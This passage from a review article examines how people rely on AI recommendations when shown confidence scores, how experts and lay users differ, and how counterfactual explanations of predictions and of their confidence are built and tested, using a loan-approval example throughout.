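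These 18 people also saw a second percentage estimating their own chance of choosing correctly. A language model produced it from their earlier choices, but Chen and colleagues had also included the correct answer to the current question in the model's instructions. People who saw a low estimate could therefore have guessed that they were about to make a mistake. The improvement may be due as much to that hint as to the AI's score.

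The study is more informative about recommendations in general. Pooled over all six designs, participants were about as willing to follow bad advice as good advice. They abandoned 94 of 203 initially right answers (46%) when the AI was wrong, and corrected 200 of 481 initially wrong answers (42%) when it was right.

In the skin cancer experiment by Cao and colleagues, participants got no feedback, so their position was closer to the new loan officer's. Each saw the network's answers in one of four ways: with no score, with the raw percentage, with a calibrated percentage, or with the calibrated score expressed as a frequency. On two of the network's three errors, its raw score was above 80%. This is how often people gave up a right first answer for the network's wrong one:

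| Display | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| No score | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) |

Over-reliance was higher with all three kinds of score than with no score, which is consistent with the claim about standalone scores. But differences this small could easily arise by chance. A study would need about 130 such cases for each display to reliably detect a true difference between 44% and 61%.

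An exploratory analysis of all disagreements, whether the network was right or wrong, gave a similar result. Adjusted for factors such as age and initial confidence, the odds of switching were 4.2 times as high with the calibrated percentage as with no score, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 14. The overall effect of display type was not statistically significant. Cao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which any statement of an AI's accuracy increased reliance on it, even a claim of 50% accuracy on a two-way choice.

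None of these experiments establishes that adding a score makes people accept more wrong recommendations overall. There is much stronger evidence that people accept more of them when the score is high than when it is low. Without a score, people may assume that the system is fairly reliable. If so, showing many low scores could reduce over-reliance, and showing many high scores could increase it.

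### Percentages and frequencies

Cao and colleagues hoped that frequencies would be easier to use than percentages. For a calibrated score of 72%, they told people that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar pictures benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. Unlike people who saw either kind of percentage, people who saw the frequencies switched more often when the network was more confident, even though all three scores came from the same network.

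This fits the result from Zhang and colleagues, who also used a frequency. But percentages can matter too, since raising or lowering them changed how often people adopted advice in the study by Li and colleagues. The frequency display exaggerated the differences between cases. Its last number is the score multiplied by itself, so a score of 90% becomes 81 out of 100 and 60% becomes 36. This widens a 30-point gap to 45 points, and people may have responded to the wider gap rather than to the wording.

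Frequencies also seemed to keep people from becoming more confident in mistakes they shared with the network. In those cases, people's confidence rose by an average of 13 points with no score and 10 with the raw percentage, but fell by about 3 with the frequency. However, frequencies did not make people better at rejecting wrong advice, and participants did not report understanding them better than percentages.

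### The quality of the score decides the outcome

In most of these experiments, people leaned towards the AI's answer when its confidence was high and towards their own when it was low, whether or not the score was reliable. The same habit can therefore improve decisions with one system and worsen them with another.

Suppose that systems C and D are each right on 80 of 100 loan applications, and that each labels 75 of its recommendations "high" and 25 "low". The officer accepts every recommendation labelled "high" and ignores the others, deciding those cases alone with 62% accuracy. (The numbers are invented.)

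| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations labelled high / low | 70 / 10 | 60 / 20 |
| Wrong recommendations labelled high / low | 5 / 15 | 15 / 5 |
| Over-reliance | 54% | 85% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 10% |
| Final accuracy | 85.5% | 75.5% |

The officer behaves in exactly the same way with both systems, but makes better decisions than C would alone and worse decisions than D would alone. Of the roughly 17 wrong recommendations that the officer accepts from D, 15 are confident errors. The officer also overrules about 8 of the 20 correct recommendations that D labels "low".

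D's labels contain no information about which recommendations are right, because 80% are right under either label. An accurate display would therefore show 80% every time. The Bayesian reasoning that applied to a person less accurate than the system would then apply to the officer too. The officer would do best to accept every recommendation, and would be right in 80 cases out of 100 instead of 75.5.

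The officer is unlikely to notice whether the system's scores are too high or too low. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, only 26% of the people who saw inflated scores recognised them as too high, and 29% of those who saw deflated scores recognised them as too low. Most thought the scores were about right.

Experience can correct this. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) used only an AI's stated confidence to predict whether it was right, and they improved with practice even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the stated confidence. But this kind of learning needs prompt feedback, which the loan officer lacks.

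Telling people that the scores are wrong does not easily solve the problem. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters then recognised that the scores were off. Those with an overconfident AI adopted wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often, and their final results did not significantly improve. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its scores.

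## Why users without domain knowledge are more exposed

A new loan officer who sees "Reject, 91% confident" has no past cases to compare it with. The officer may also not know how often such systems fail, lack confidence in their own judgment, and misjudge their own skill. Each of these factors could lead to over-reliance, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Lay users may accept wrong recommendations more often than experts do, even when they see no score. Suppose the two groups accept them at these invented rates.

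| | Without a score | With a score |
|---|---|---|
| Lay users | 60% | 75% |
| Experts | 40% | 45% |

If everyone saw a score, a researcher would find a gap of 30 percentage points between lay users and experts, but 20 of those points would exist without the score. The score would add 15 points among lay users and 5 among experts, so it would harm lay users by 10 points more. Statisticians call this 10-point difference an interaction. Measuring it requires testing both groups with and without the score, and almost every study of experts and novices tests them under only one of those conditions.

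### Checking the recommendation against the case

Gaube and colleagues compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients with the help of written advice that included no confidence score. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI.

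Among the less specialised physicians, 42% gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and 17% were right both times. Among the radiologists, 28% were wrong both times and 28% were right both times. These figures imply that, when the advice was wrong, the less specialised physicians gave a wrong diagnosis about 62% of the time and the radiologists about 50% of the time.

The radiologists may have been better at reading X-rays. No physician worked without advice, so the experiment can't separate skill from resistance to advice. Both groups performed better with correct advice than with incorrect advice, by 40% for radiologists and 38% for the others. This suggests that the radiologists made fewer mistakes overall but were still influenced by the advice.

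*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a breast-imaging study with 20 residents and 300 evaluations, found a larger gap among trainees. Advanced residents' odds of following a wrong AI estimate were 0.09 times those of early-stage residents (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.30). At that ratio, if early-stage residents followed half of the wrong estimates, advanced residents would follow about 8%.

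In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that underlines relevant behaviours in a child's medical notes and suggests whether the child has autism. The 21 participants, about half of whom had completed their medical training, each judged two cases with the software and two without. When they used the software, 62.5% of their decisions were right if its suggestion was right, and 40.0% if it was wrong. Participants still in training were never right when the suggestion was wrong, while those who had finished were right 67% of the time.

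That contrast is statistically significant in the study's analysis, but it rests on ten decisions, four by trainees and six by the others. Trainees tossing a coin would get all four wrong one time in 16. In six of the ten decisions, the notes also contained a sentence, left in by mistake, saying that the child had autism. The software calculates probabilities but doesn't display them, so this study doesn't test the effect of showing users a score either.

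### Knowing how often the system fails

Without feedback, a user's main clue that a system is unreliable is that it disagrees with them. That clue is only as good as the user's own judgment. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the person and the system make independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives these rates:

| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with a system that is 90% accurate | Agreement with a system that is 65% accurate |
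|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 62% |
| 60% | 58% | 53% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% |

An expert who knows their own accuracy could tell a system with reliable confidence scores from one with inflated scores after a few dozen cases. Someone who is right 60% of the time would need about 20 times as many cases, and someone who is guessing would never notice the difference. A lay user may therefore use an unreliable system for months without learning that its "91%" confidence score is inflated.

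The experts in these studies seemed better at noticing bad advice. The radiologists studied by Gaube and colleagues rated wrong advice about 1.0 point lower than right advice, while the less specialised physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. In the breast-imaging study, advanced residents had a median confidence of 5 in right AI estimates and 1 in wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 among early-stage residents.

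These ratings show that experts can recognise individual errors, but not that lay users over-rely on AI because they don't know its overall failure rate. To test that, researchers would have to tell some experts and some lay users the true rate and leave others to guess. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals and found none that considered giving users feedback on performance.

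### Confidence to set against the score

People who are less sure of their own answer are more likely to give it up. The clearest figures come from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The 27 participants, all master's students with scientific or technical backgrounds, chose the missing panel in pattern puzzles. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own.

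The analysis covered 206 cases in which the student and the AI had chosen different answers. Students switched to the AI's answer in 81.8% of cases when their confidence was 1 and in 35.9% when it was 5. With each additional point of confidence, the odds of switching fell by 42%, after adjusting for whether the student and the AI were right.

Much of this pattern is reasonable. The students had learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so a student with little idea of the answer had good reason to switch to its answer. But their confidence was a poor guide to their ability. Before seeing the AI's answer, they rated their confidence at 3.66 out of 5 on average, though only 37% of their first answers were right. High confidence could therefore lead a student to keep a wrong answer as well as to reject a wrong one from the AI.

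The researchers chose this analysis after collecting the data, and they did not vary the students' confidence, so something else about the students or the puzzles may explain part of the relationship. The screen also showed the AI's overall accuracy but no score for each answer, so these figures can't show that people with low confidence give extra weight to a score of 91%. However, Jackson and colleagues cite two other studies that found the same basic link, with less confident clinicians switching to conflicting AI advice more often.

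This explains why lay users are more exposed only if they are also less confident than experts, which they often are. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear diagnosis by primary care physicians and medical students, participants with at least 11 years of experience were the most confident and those with five years or less were the least. But experience can also teach people how easily they make mistakes, and in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, expert endoscopists were less confident on average than non-experts.

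### Misjudging one's own skill

Lay users who underestimate their own skill will defer too much to the AI, which leaves them more exposed to wrong recommendations. Those who overestimate it will defer too little, and the same mistake can make trained people reject help they need.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Everyone first studied guidelines on how to praise students effectively, then judged whether examples of praise followed them. Participants judged 20 examples without AI and 20 with an AI's answer, as well as three further sets with explanations. The AI was right on 16 of every 20, and it showed no confidence scores. This is how often participants gave a wrong answer:

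| | Tutors | Lay users |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, its answer hidden | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI wrong, its answer shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| AI right, its answer hidden | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| AI right, its answer shown | 20.6% | 13.4% |

Seeing the AI's wrong answers raised errors by 14 points among tutors and 22 points among lay users. Seeing its right answers reduced errors by 4.5 points among tutors and 9 points among lay users. Lay users therefore seem to have followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, but these differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

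The tutors were more cautious than the lay users but no more skilled. Without AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the lay users 71.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the AI's answer, the figures were 70.3% and 74.2%. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that the tutors were sceptical or confident in their own expertise, but they didn't measure that confidence. The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39 for the lay users, so training may not explain the whole difference in caution.

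*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) directly measured people's opinion of their own expertise. 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. One group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial, but they picked two of the first six decisions at random to show "No advice available".

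On the last two decisions, both groups received advice that differed from their first choice. This is how often people switched to the AI's recommendation:

| Rating of own financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two groups responded differently to abstention, as the researchers had predicted before collecting the data. Most of the difference came from the increase among self-rated experts, since the decrease among the others could have been due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. Abstention seems to have spared self-rated experts some of the work of comparing advice with their own views, while less confident users still had to make an unfamiliar decision alone.

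An AI adviser that stays silent when it has little to offer gives users a crude signal of confidence. This experiment shows that this signal can affect people differently depending on how they see themselves. However, the AI showed no confidence score, and its advice was always one of the two equally good options for each decision. The experiment therefore measures willingness to take good advice and can't show whether abstention reduces over-reliance.

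### Where experts are no safer

Expertise does not prevent anchoring. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) asked German legal professionals to sentence a shoplifter. Before deciding, participants rolled a pair of dice, loaded to total 3 or 9, to set the prosecutor's demand in months. Those who rolled 9 chose sentences averaging about eight months, while those who rolled 3 averaged about five. The effect was no smaller among more experienced participants.

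This experiment comes closer than any study of AI advice to showing a pure anchoring effect in experts, because the participants had no reason to think the dice roll was relevant to the case. The result also fits the idea that an anchor brings matching facts to mind, since professionals have many facts to recall. But the length of a prison sentence is a number, so the effect could be smaller for a two-way choice, such as an experienced loan officer's decision to accept or reject.

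Experts and non-experts also followed wrong AI advice at similar rates in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists assessed videos with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. When the AI was wrong and the endoscopist had been right without it, non-experts changed to a wrong diagnosis in 15 of 52 cases (29%) and experts in 5 of 18 (28%).

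The difference is not statistically significant, but only four of the endoscopists were experts. With 18 relevant decisions, the true rate among experts could easily be 10% or 50%. The study therefore provides no evidence of a difference, but it doesn't rule one out.

*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* found that expert endoscopists were worse than non-experts at distinguishing good AI advice from bad, contrary to the expected pattern. Experts were more likely to accept a wrong warning that a growth was an adenoma, which can become cancerous. This may have been deliberate caution, because missing an adenoma is usually worse than investigating a harmless growth. Counting every accepted error as a failure of judgment ignores this difference in harm.

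Experts also reject advice that would have helped them. In the Barrett's study, endoscopists made a wrong diagnosis despite correct AI guidance in 16% of all cases. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, experts in competitive question answering missed a chance to benefit from the AI in 3.9% of cases but made an error by following it in only 1.7%.

The pattern was much stronger among the 223 dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025). The dermatologists rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", then saw the AI's rating as a percentage on the same scale. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, they corrected their answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the AI was wrong and they had been right,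 they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%).

The dermatologists ignored good advice as readily as bad, so their resistance was not a sign of good judgment. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose by about one percentage point from about 64%, although the AI alone was right on 79% of the lesions. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI slightly less. The study's scoring somewhat exaggerates the resistance because it counted ratings between 41 and 60 as wrong. For example, a dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 after seeing a correct rating of 83 had taken much of the advice, but the study did not count this as a correction.

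These mixed findings are typical of the medical literature. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, nine studies found that AI assistance improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six found a greater benefit for non-experts, and two found a greater benefit for experts. Five studies found that experts agreed with AI less often, while five found no clear relationship. All the participants were health professionals, so the review provides little evidence about people with no training.

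### Whether the score itself makes the difference

Most of these studies can't answer this question because they displayed no confidence score:

| Study | What the screen showed about the AI's certainty |
|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Nothing |
| Chen, Li and colleagues | Nothing |
| Leroy and colleagues | Nothing |
| Roser and colleagues | No probability, only highlighted areas |
| Wolczynski and colleagues | No score, but sometimes no advice |
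| Cohen and colleagues, analysis of students' confidence | General accuracy of 76% |
| The breast-imaging study | A risk estimate |
| Küper and colleagues | A percentage for each lesion, shown to everyone |

Dermatologists who saw the AI's percentage in the experiment by Küper and colleagues gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 14% of cases, while lay users who saw a raw percentage in the skin cancer experiment by Cao and colleagues did so in 50%. But lay users who saw no score also gave up 44% of their right answers. The two experiments used different pictures and scoring rules, and Küper and colleagues had no group without percentages. The comparison suggests that lay users are more exposed to wrong recommendations, but it doesn't show that the score widens the gap.

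Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing this in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*. They asked 201 people recruited online to identify plants and animals in 32 pictures, first alone and then with ranked suggestions from an AI. About half also saw the AI's probability for each suggestion, with a coloured bar. Afterwards, everyone rated their own knowledge of plants and animals from 1 to 6.

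The AI's top suggestion was right for 59% of the pictures. Participants who saw probabilities were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw only the ranked suggestions. The probabilities therefore helped on average, perhaps because a low figure encouraged people to consider the AI's other suggestions.

Subramanian and colleagues found that the effect of showing probabilities on people's confidence depended on how they rated their own knowledge. For animal pictures, the fitted model implies that probabilities raised confidence by about 12 percentage points for people at the bottom of the knowledge scale, made no difference at a rating of 4, and lowered confidence by about 8 points at the top. The result for plants was similar but did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. They found no evidence that the effect on accuracy depended on self-rated knowledge.

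The effect of showing the AI's probabilities depended on domain knowledge, which partly supports the concern about lay users. The people who knew least became more confident in their answers when they saw the probabilities. A badly inflated score might also make them more confident in the AI's mistakes. In this experiment, though, they became more confident without becoming less accurate, and the study did not report how often people accepted wrong suggestions with and without probabilities.

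Self-rated knowledge is also a weak measure of expertise. Participants rated themselves after the task, so the AI's probabilities may have changed how much they thought they knew. None of those who saw probabilities rated their plant knowledge above 3.6, and few, if any, were real experts.

A direct test would need experts and lay users, each with and without a score, and enough wrong recommendations to compare all four groups. Reliably detecting a 10-point interaction like the one in the invented example would take about 700 independent decisions on wrong recommendations in each group. The study of Barrett's oesophagus had 18 such decisions from experts who had started with the right answer.

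## How counterfactual explanations are built, for a prediction and for its confidence

Suppose the loan officer's screen adds a sentence below "Reject, 91% confident": "If the account balance had been $30,000 instead of $25,000, the system would have approved the loan." The officer can check the $25,000 figure in this counterfactual explanation against a bank statement. A *feature attribution*, another common type of explanation, would list the inputs that weighed most in the decision, perhaps balance and salary, but wouldn't state how much either would have to change to reverse it.

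A similar sentence, called a *counterfactual of confidence*, can explain the score: "If the balance had been $28,170, the system would still have rejected the loan, but with 70% confidence." Programs produce both kinds of sentence by searching for a small change to the application, and how they search determines which of many possible sentences the officer reads.

### The search for a small change

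Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to explain automated decisions to the people they affect without describing the model's inner workings. Their program looks for an altered input *x′* that solves this problem:

min over *x′*, max over *λ*: *λ* (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the original application, *f*(*x′*) is the model's output for the altered one, and *y′* is the target output. The first term grows as the output gets further from the target, and the second, the distance *d*, grows as the altered application gets further from the original. The weight *λ* sets how much missing the target counts relative to changing the application. The program finds the best *x′* for a small *λ*, then raises *λ* and searches again until the output is close enough to the target.

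The program measures distance by dividing the size of the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is how far its values typically lie from the median, and adding up the results. A change of $5,000 therefore counts for less in a feature that varies widely between applicants. Adding absolute differences instead of squared ones favours solutions that change only a few features, and such solutions are easier to put into a sentence.

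*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) uses a simple loan rule as an example. The system calculates salary + 5 × balance − $225,000 and approves the loan if the result is zero or more. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 gets −$25,000, so the system rejects the application.

Some invented figures complete the example. Suppose the system converts the result into a probability of approval with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−result/10,800)). This applicant's probability is 9%, so the screen shows "Reject, 91% confident". Suppose also that the median absolute deviation is $20,000 for salaries and $10,000 for balances. Here are three of the changes that would reach the threshold:

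| Change | Salary | Balance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance only | $75,000 | $30,000 | 0.50 |
| Both | $85,000 | $28,000 | 0.80 |
| Salary only | $100,000 | $25,000 | 1.25 |

Raising only the balance is the smallest change, so the officer reads about that one. The program searches for it with a target approval probability of 50%. When *λ* is 1, the best solution is to change nothing, because the penalty for missing the target is only 0.17, while the penalty for reaching it would be 0.50. When *λ* is 10, the program raises the balance to $29,623 and the probability to 46%, which is still a rejection. When *λ* is 100, it raises them to $29,963 and 49.6%.

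A different measure of distance can produce a different explanation for the same model and applicant. If the median absolute deviation of balances were only $2,500, the change in balance would have a distance of 2.00, and the officer would then read that the salary should have been $100,000.

The choice of distance changed the explanations that Wachter and colleagues got for a network that predicted law students' first-year grades. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. With plain squared differences, some answers included impossible earlier grade averages, such as −1.6 and 8.4. The weighted distance described above left those averages unchanged and changed the students' entrance exam scores instead. For the black students in the sample, it also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

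The smallest change can also be meaningless. An image classifier may switch its answer after pixel changes that people can barely see. Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals would not reliably explain image classifications until researchers could better describe what makes an image realistic. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still lists unrealistic or meaningless changes as a common result of searching for the nearest counterfactual. Loan applications are easier because each feature already has a meaning that a loan officer can understand.

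### Several counterfactuals at once

An applicant who can't save another $5,000 may want to know about other routes to approval. DiCE, a software library introduced by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, returns several counterfactuals that differ from one another. For *k* counterfactuals, *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, it minimises this quantity:

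average of yloss(*f*(*c*ᵢ), *y*) + *λ*₁ × average of dist(*c*ᵢ, *x*) − *λ*₂ × diversity(*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ)

The first term penalises counterfactuals that don't get the desired decision, *y*. This penalty falls to zero once the desired decision has a probability of about 73%. If the penalty applied all the way to 100%, it would push the search towards larger changes than the applicant needs. The second term keeps the counterfactuals close to the original application, as in the earlier method.

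The third term rewards counterfactuals for being far apart. DiCE builds a matrix from the distances between them and takes its determinant. For two counterfactuals, this simplifies to 1 − 1/(1 + dist)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. In the loan example, the balance-only and salary-only changes differ by an average of 0.875 per feature, which gives a diversity of about 0.72. Two nearly identical balance changes would score close to 0, so this term favors including the salary change even though it is larger.

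Mothilal and colleagues tried DiCE on data from the online lender LendingClub. Their model predicted that one applicant, with an income of $69,996, would default. DiCE produced four counterfactuals, one of which lowered the applicant's income to $61,477 but raised the loan grade from D to B and changed the loan's purpose from debt to a purchase. All four improved the loan grade. LendingClub assigns that grade, so the applicant can't simply change it, but a loan officer could check whether it was right.

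Other features cannot change, or can change only in one direction. In US census data, more than a third of the counterfactuals that altered a person's education were infeasible. Most of these gave the person a higher degree without making them older. DiCE therefore lets users hold features constant or limit their ranges, and filter out impossible combinations afterwards. Researchers still build on this design, as in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026).

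Fixing a feature makes sense when the explanation is advice to an applicant, but it can hide problems from the person overseeing the system. On data about bail decisions, DiCE produced a counterfactual in which changing a defendant's race to white reversed the model's prediction that the defendant would reoffend. The defendant can't act on this, but a judge would have good reason to distrust the prediction. If the designer had fixed race, the judge would never have seen this counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the inputs the decision depends on.

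### A counterfactual for the score

An officer may also want to know why the system is so confident. Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, adapted the search to answer questions such as "Why is the model 70% confident instead of 40% or less?" Their program looks for a small change to the input that meets three conditions:

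- The confidence score must move past a threshold *T*, such as 40%, in the direction the user asked about.
- The predicted class must stay the same.
- The altered input must differ from the original.

The conference version, *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023), defines the search as minimising the weighted distance plus the gap between the new score and the threshold *T*. This favours a score just past *T* over one far beyond it.

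Le and colleagues measured confidence by the margin between the two classes. If *P* is the probability of one class, the score is:

*U* = |2*P* − 1|

On this scale, the loan officer's 91% becomes 82%. For that figure to fall below 40%, the probability of rejection must fall below 70%, which requires a balance of slightly more than $28,170.

The preprint's main example is a 34-year-old service worker who is divorced or widowed. The model predicts an income below $50,000, and this prediction stays the same for all three values of marital status:

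| Marital status | Score on screen | Probability of an income below $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Divorced or widowed (actual) | 91.5% | 96% |
| Married | 43.6% | 72% |
| Never married | 94.4% | 97% |

A score of 43.6% means that the model gives its prediction a probability of 72%, but a lay reader could easily take it to mean that the prediction is more likely wrong than right. With only two classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 50%, while its margin can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The two papers make this mistake more likely by introducing a confidence score as the chance that the prediction is correct and then using the margin in their examples. In the conference version's example, a 63-year-old service worker's score would fall from 57.8% to 30.1% if the person were a manager, which corresponds to a fall in probability from 79% to 65%.

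If people saw margins like these on real cases and read them as probabilities, they might reject many correct recommendations. This would also reduce over-reliance, but only because they had misunderstood the number. A designer could avoid this by converting the margin back to a probability before displaying it.

Few methods explain confidence in this way. *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) reviews many counterfactual methods for image classifiers and finds none that does. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026) lets the user choose how confident the system should be in the new decision. In the loan example, a balance of $30,000 just reaches the threshold, where the probability of approval is 50%. The applicant would need about $34,700 for the system to approve the loan with 90% confidence. "The system would have approved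 the loan" is true in both cases, so an officer who reads it without a confidence score can't tell whether the approval was narrow or confident.

### What two user studies measured

Le and colleagues tested their explanations in two studies, each with 90 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One study used the income data, and the other used a model that predicted whether employees would leave their company. In each study, 30 people saw counterfactuals in a table, 30 saw a graph of how the score changed as one feature varied, and 30 saw no explanation.

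All participants answered ten questions about which of three people with the same predicted class would get the highest confidence score. In one question, the three people differed only in occupation. Participants gained one point for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one, but they could avoid the risk by saying they didn't have enough information.

Both kinds of explanation clearly helped with this task. In the income study, a randomly chosen person with a table would outscore a randomly chosen person without an explanation about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for graphs was 81%. In the employee study, it was about 93% for both tables and graphs. The studies found no clear difference in understanding between the two.

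The comparison is less informative than these figures suggest. The conference version confirms that the group without explanations saw only the three descriptions and the predicted class, with no confidence scores. Those participants had little information for guessing which score was highest, and random guessing would lose a point per question on average. The other two groups saw scores for similar cases, so their advantage could come from the scores, the counterfactuals or both. A fourth group that saw a standalone score for each example would have helped to separate these effects.

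On questions about categories such as occupation, 635 of the 690 written reasons coded as correct relied on the examples participants had seen, without describing a wider pattern. Someone who had just read that "service" had a higher score than "manager" could pick the service worker. Questions about numbers such as age or pay required more inference, and 395 of the 399 correct reasons described a trend. Participants therefore seem to have learned something from the explanations about how the score behaved, at least for a simple model in which every trend was a steady rise or fall.

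In the employee study, the screen showed some categories as numbers, and many people wrongly assumed that a higher number meant a higher score. Others wouldn't apply a trend to a new case because the job in the question differed from the job in the example. One person shown a table chose an employee with a daily pay rate of 247 because that was closest to the 400 in the example, although the trend pointed to the lowest rate.

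Participants who saw explanations also reported more trust in the model. The trust measure combined eight ratings, including how reliable and safe the model seemed.

The evidence for this is weaker than the reported p-values imply. The smallest difference, for tables in the income study, was equivalent to about a 60% chance that someone in the table group would give a higher rating than someone in the group without explanations. With 30 people in each group, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six, but the preprint reports a p-value below 0.001. The analysis seems to have treated each person's eight ratings as if they came from eight different people.

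Even a well-established rise in trust would not rule out over-reliance, because people who trust a system more may accept more of its wrong recommendations along with the right ones. Neither study can show whether this happened, because participants never accepted or rejected a recommendation and never learned whether one was wrong. Le and colleagues left the effect on decisions to future work.

### True of the model, but not always of the world

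A counterfactual explanation can describe a model accurately even when the model is wrong. The LendingClub network that Mothilal and colleagues explained was right about only 66% of the loans in its test set, but each valid counterfactual still accurately stated what the network would have predicted. The loan officer who reads about the $30,000 balance learns where the system's prediction changes, but not whether it should change there.

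The explanation is therefore more useful for catching errors in the data than errors in the rule. If someone typed $25,000 when the statement shows $31,000, the officer can find the mistake without knowing anything about lending. Wachter and colleagues considered this kind of guided check for inaccurate data an important use of counterfactuals. But if the data are right and the rule gives too much weight to savings, the officer needs to know something about borrowers to object. A new officer may take the explanation as a justification, since "the balance was $5,000 too low" sounds like a good reason to reject a loan.

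Many counterfactuals are true of the same application. The system would have approved this one with a balance of $30,000, with a salary of $100,000, or with a salary of $80,000 and a balance of $29,000. An officer who reads only the first may check only the balance and miss a mistake in the salary.

A counterfactual also does not predict what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed. The salary-only counterfactual keeps the balance at $25,000, but people who earn more usually save more. In the example from Karimi and colleagues, people save 30% of their salary, so a $10,000 raise adds $3,000 to the balance. The applicant would then reach the threshold with a salary of $85,000, rather than the $100,000 in the explanation.

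Lay users may confuse how a model works with how the world works. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The 93 participants in their first experiment considered nine factors, from an advanced degree to an office plant. One group was told nothing about an AI. Another was told that an AI had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, such as that the AI would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

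Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to increase his salary. Those who saw counterfactuals gave higher recommendation ratings than both other groups, but their expectations were not detectably higher than those of the group that saw only the prediction. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have made people more inclined to treat the factors as causes of a high salary, without making them think the factors predicted salary any better. Recommendations for getting a degree or switching sector hardly changed, perhaps because participants already rated them highly.

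The second experiment, with 271 people, found the same result and tested a correction. Some participants also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that the factors they use don't necessarily cause higher salaries. Among people who saw counterfactuals, those who read the note gave lower recommendations than those who didn't. Their recommendations were not clearly different from those of people who saw only the prediction.

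The effect in the first experiment was small, and the researchers invented the counterfactuals instead of taking them from a working model. All nine pointed towards a higher salary. Still, the result is a reason for caution with people who don't know a field. Participants knew enough about salaries to be sceptical of the office plant, and Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in less familiar fields. A new loan officer might believe that a large balance makes someone repay, when it may only indicate a steady income.

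### Points and regions

The examples so far describe a single point, such as a balance of exactly $30,000. A region gives a range for each feature instead. In the loan example, the system would approve any applicant with a salary between $75,000 and $85,000 and a balance between $30,000 and $40,000.

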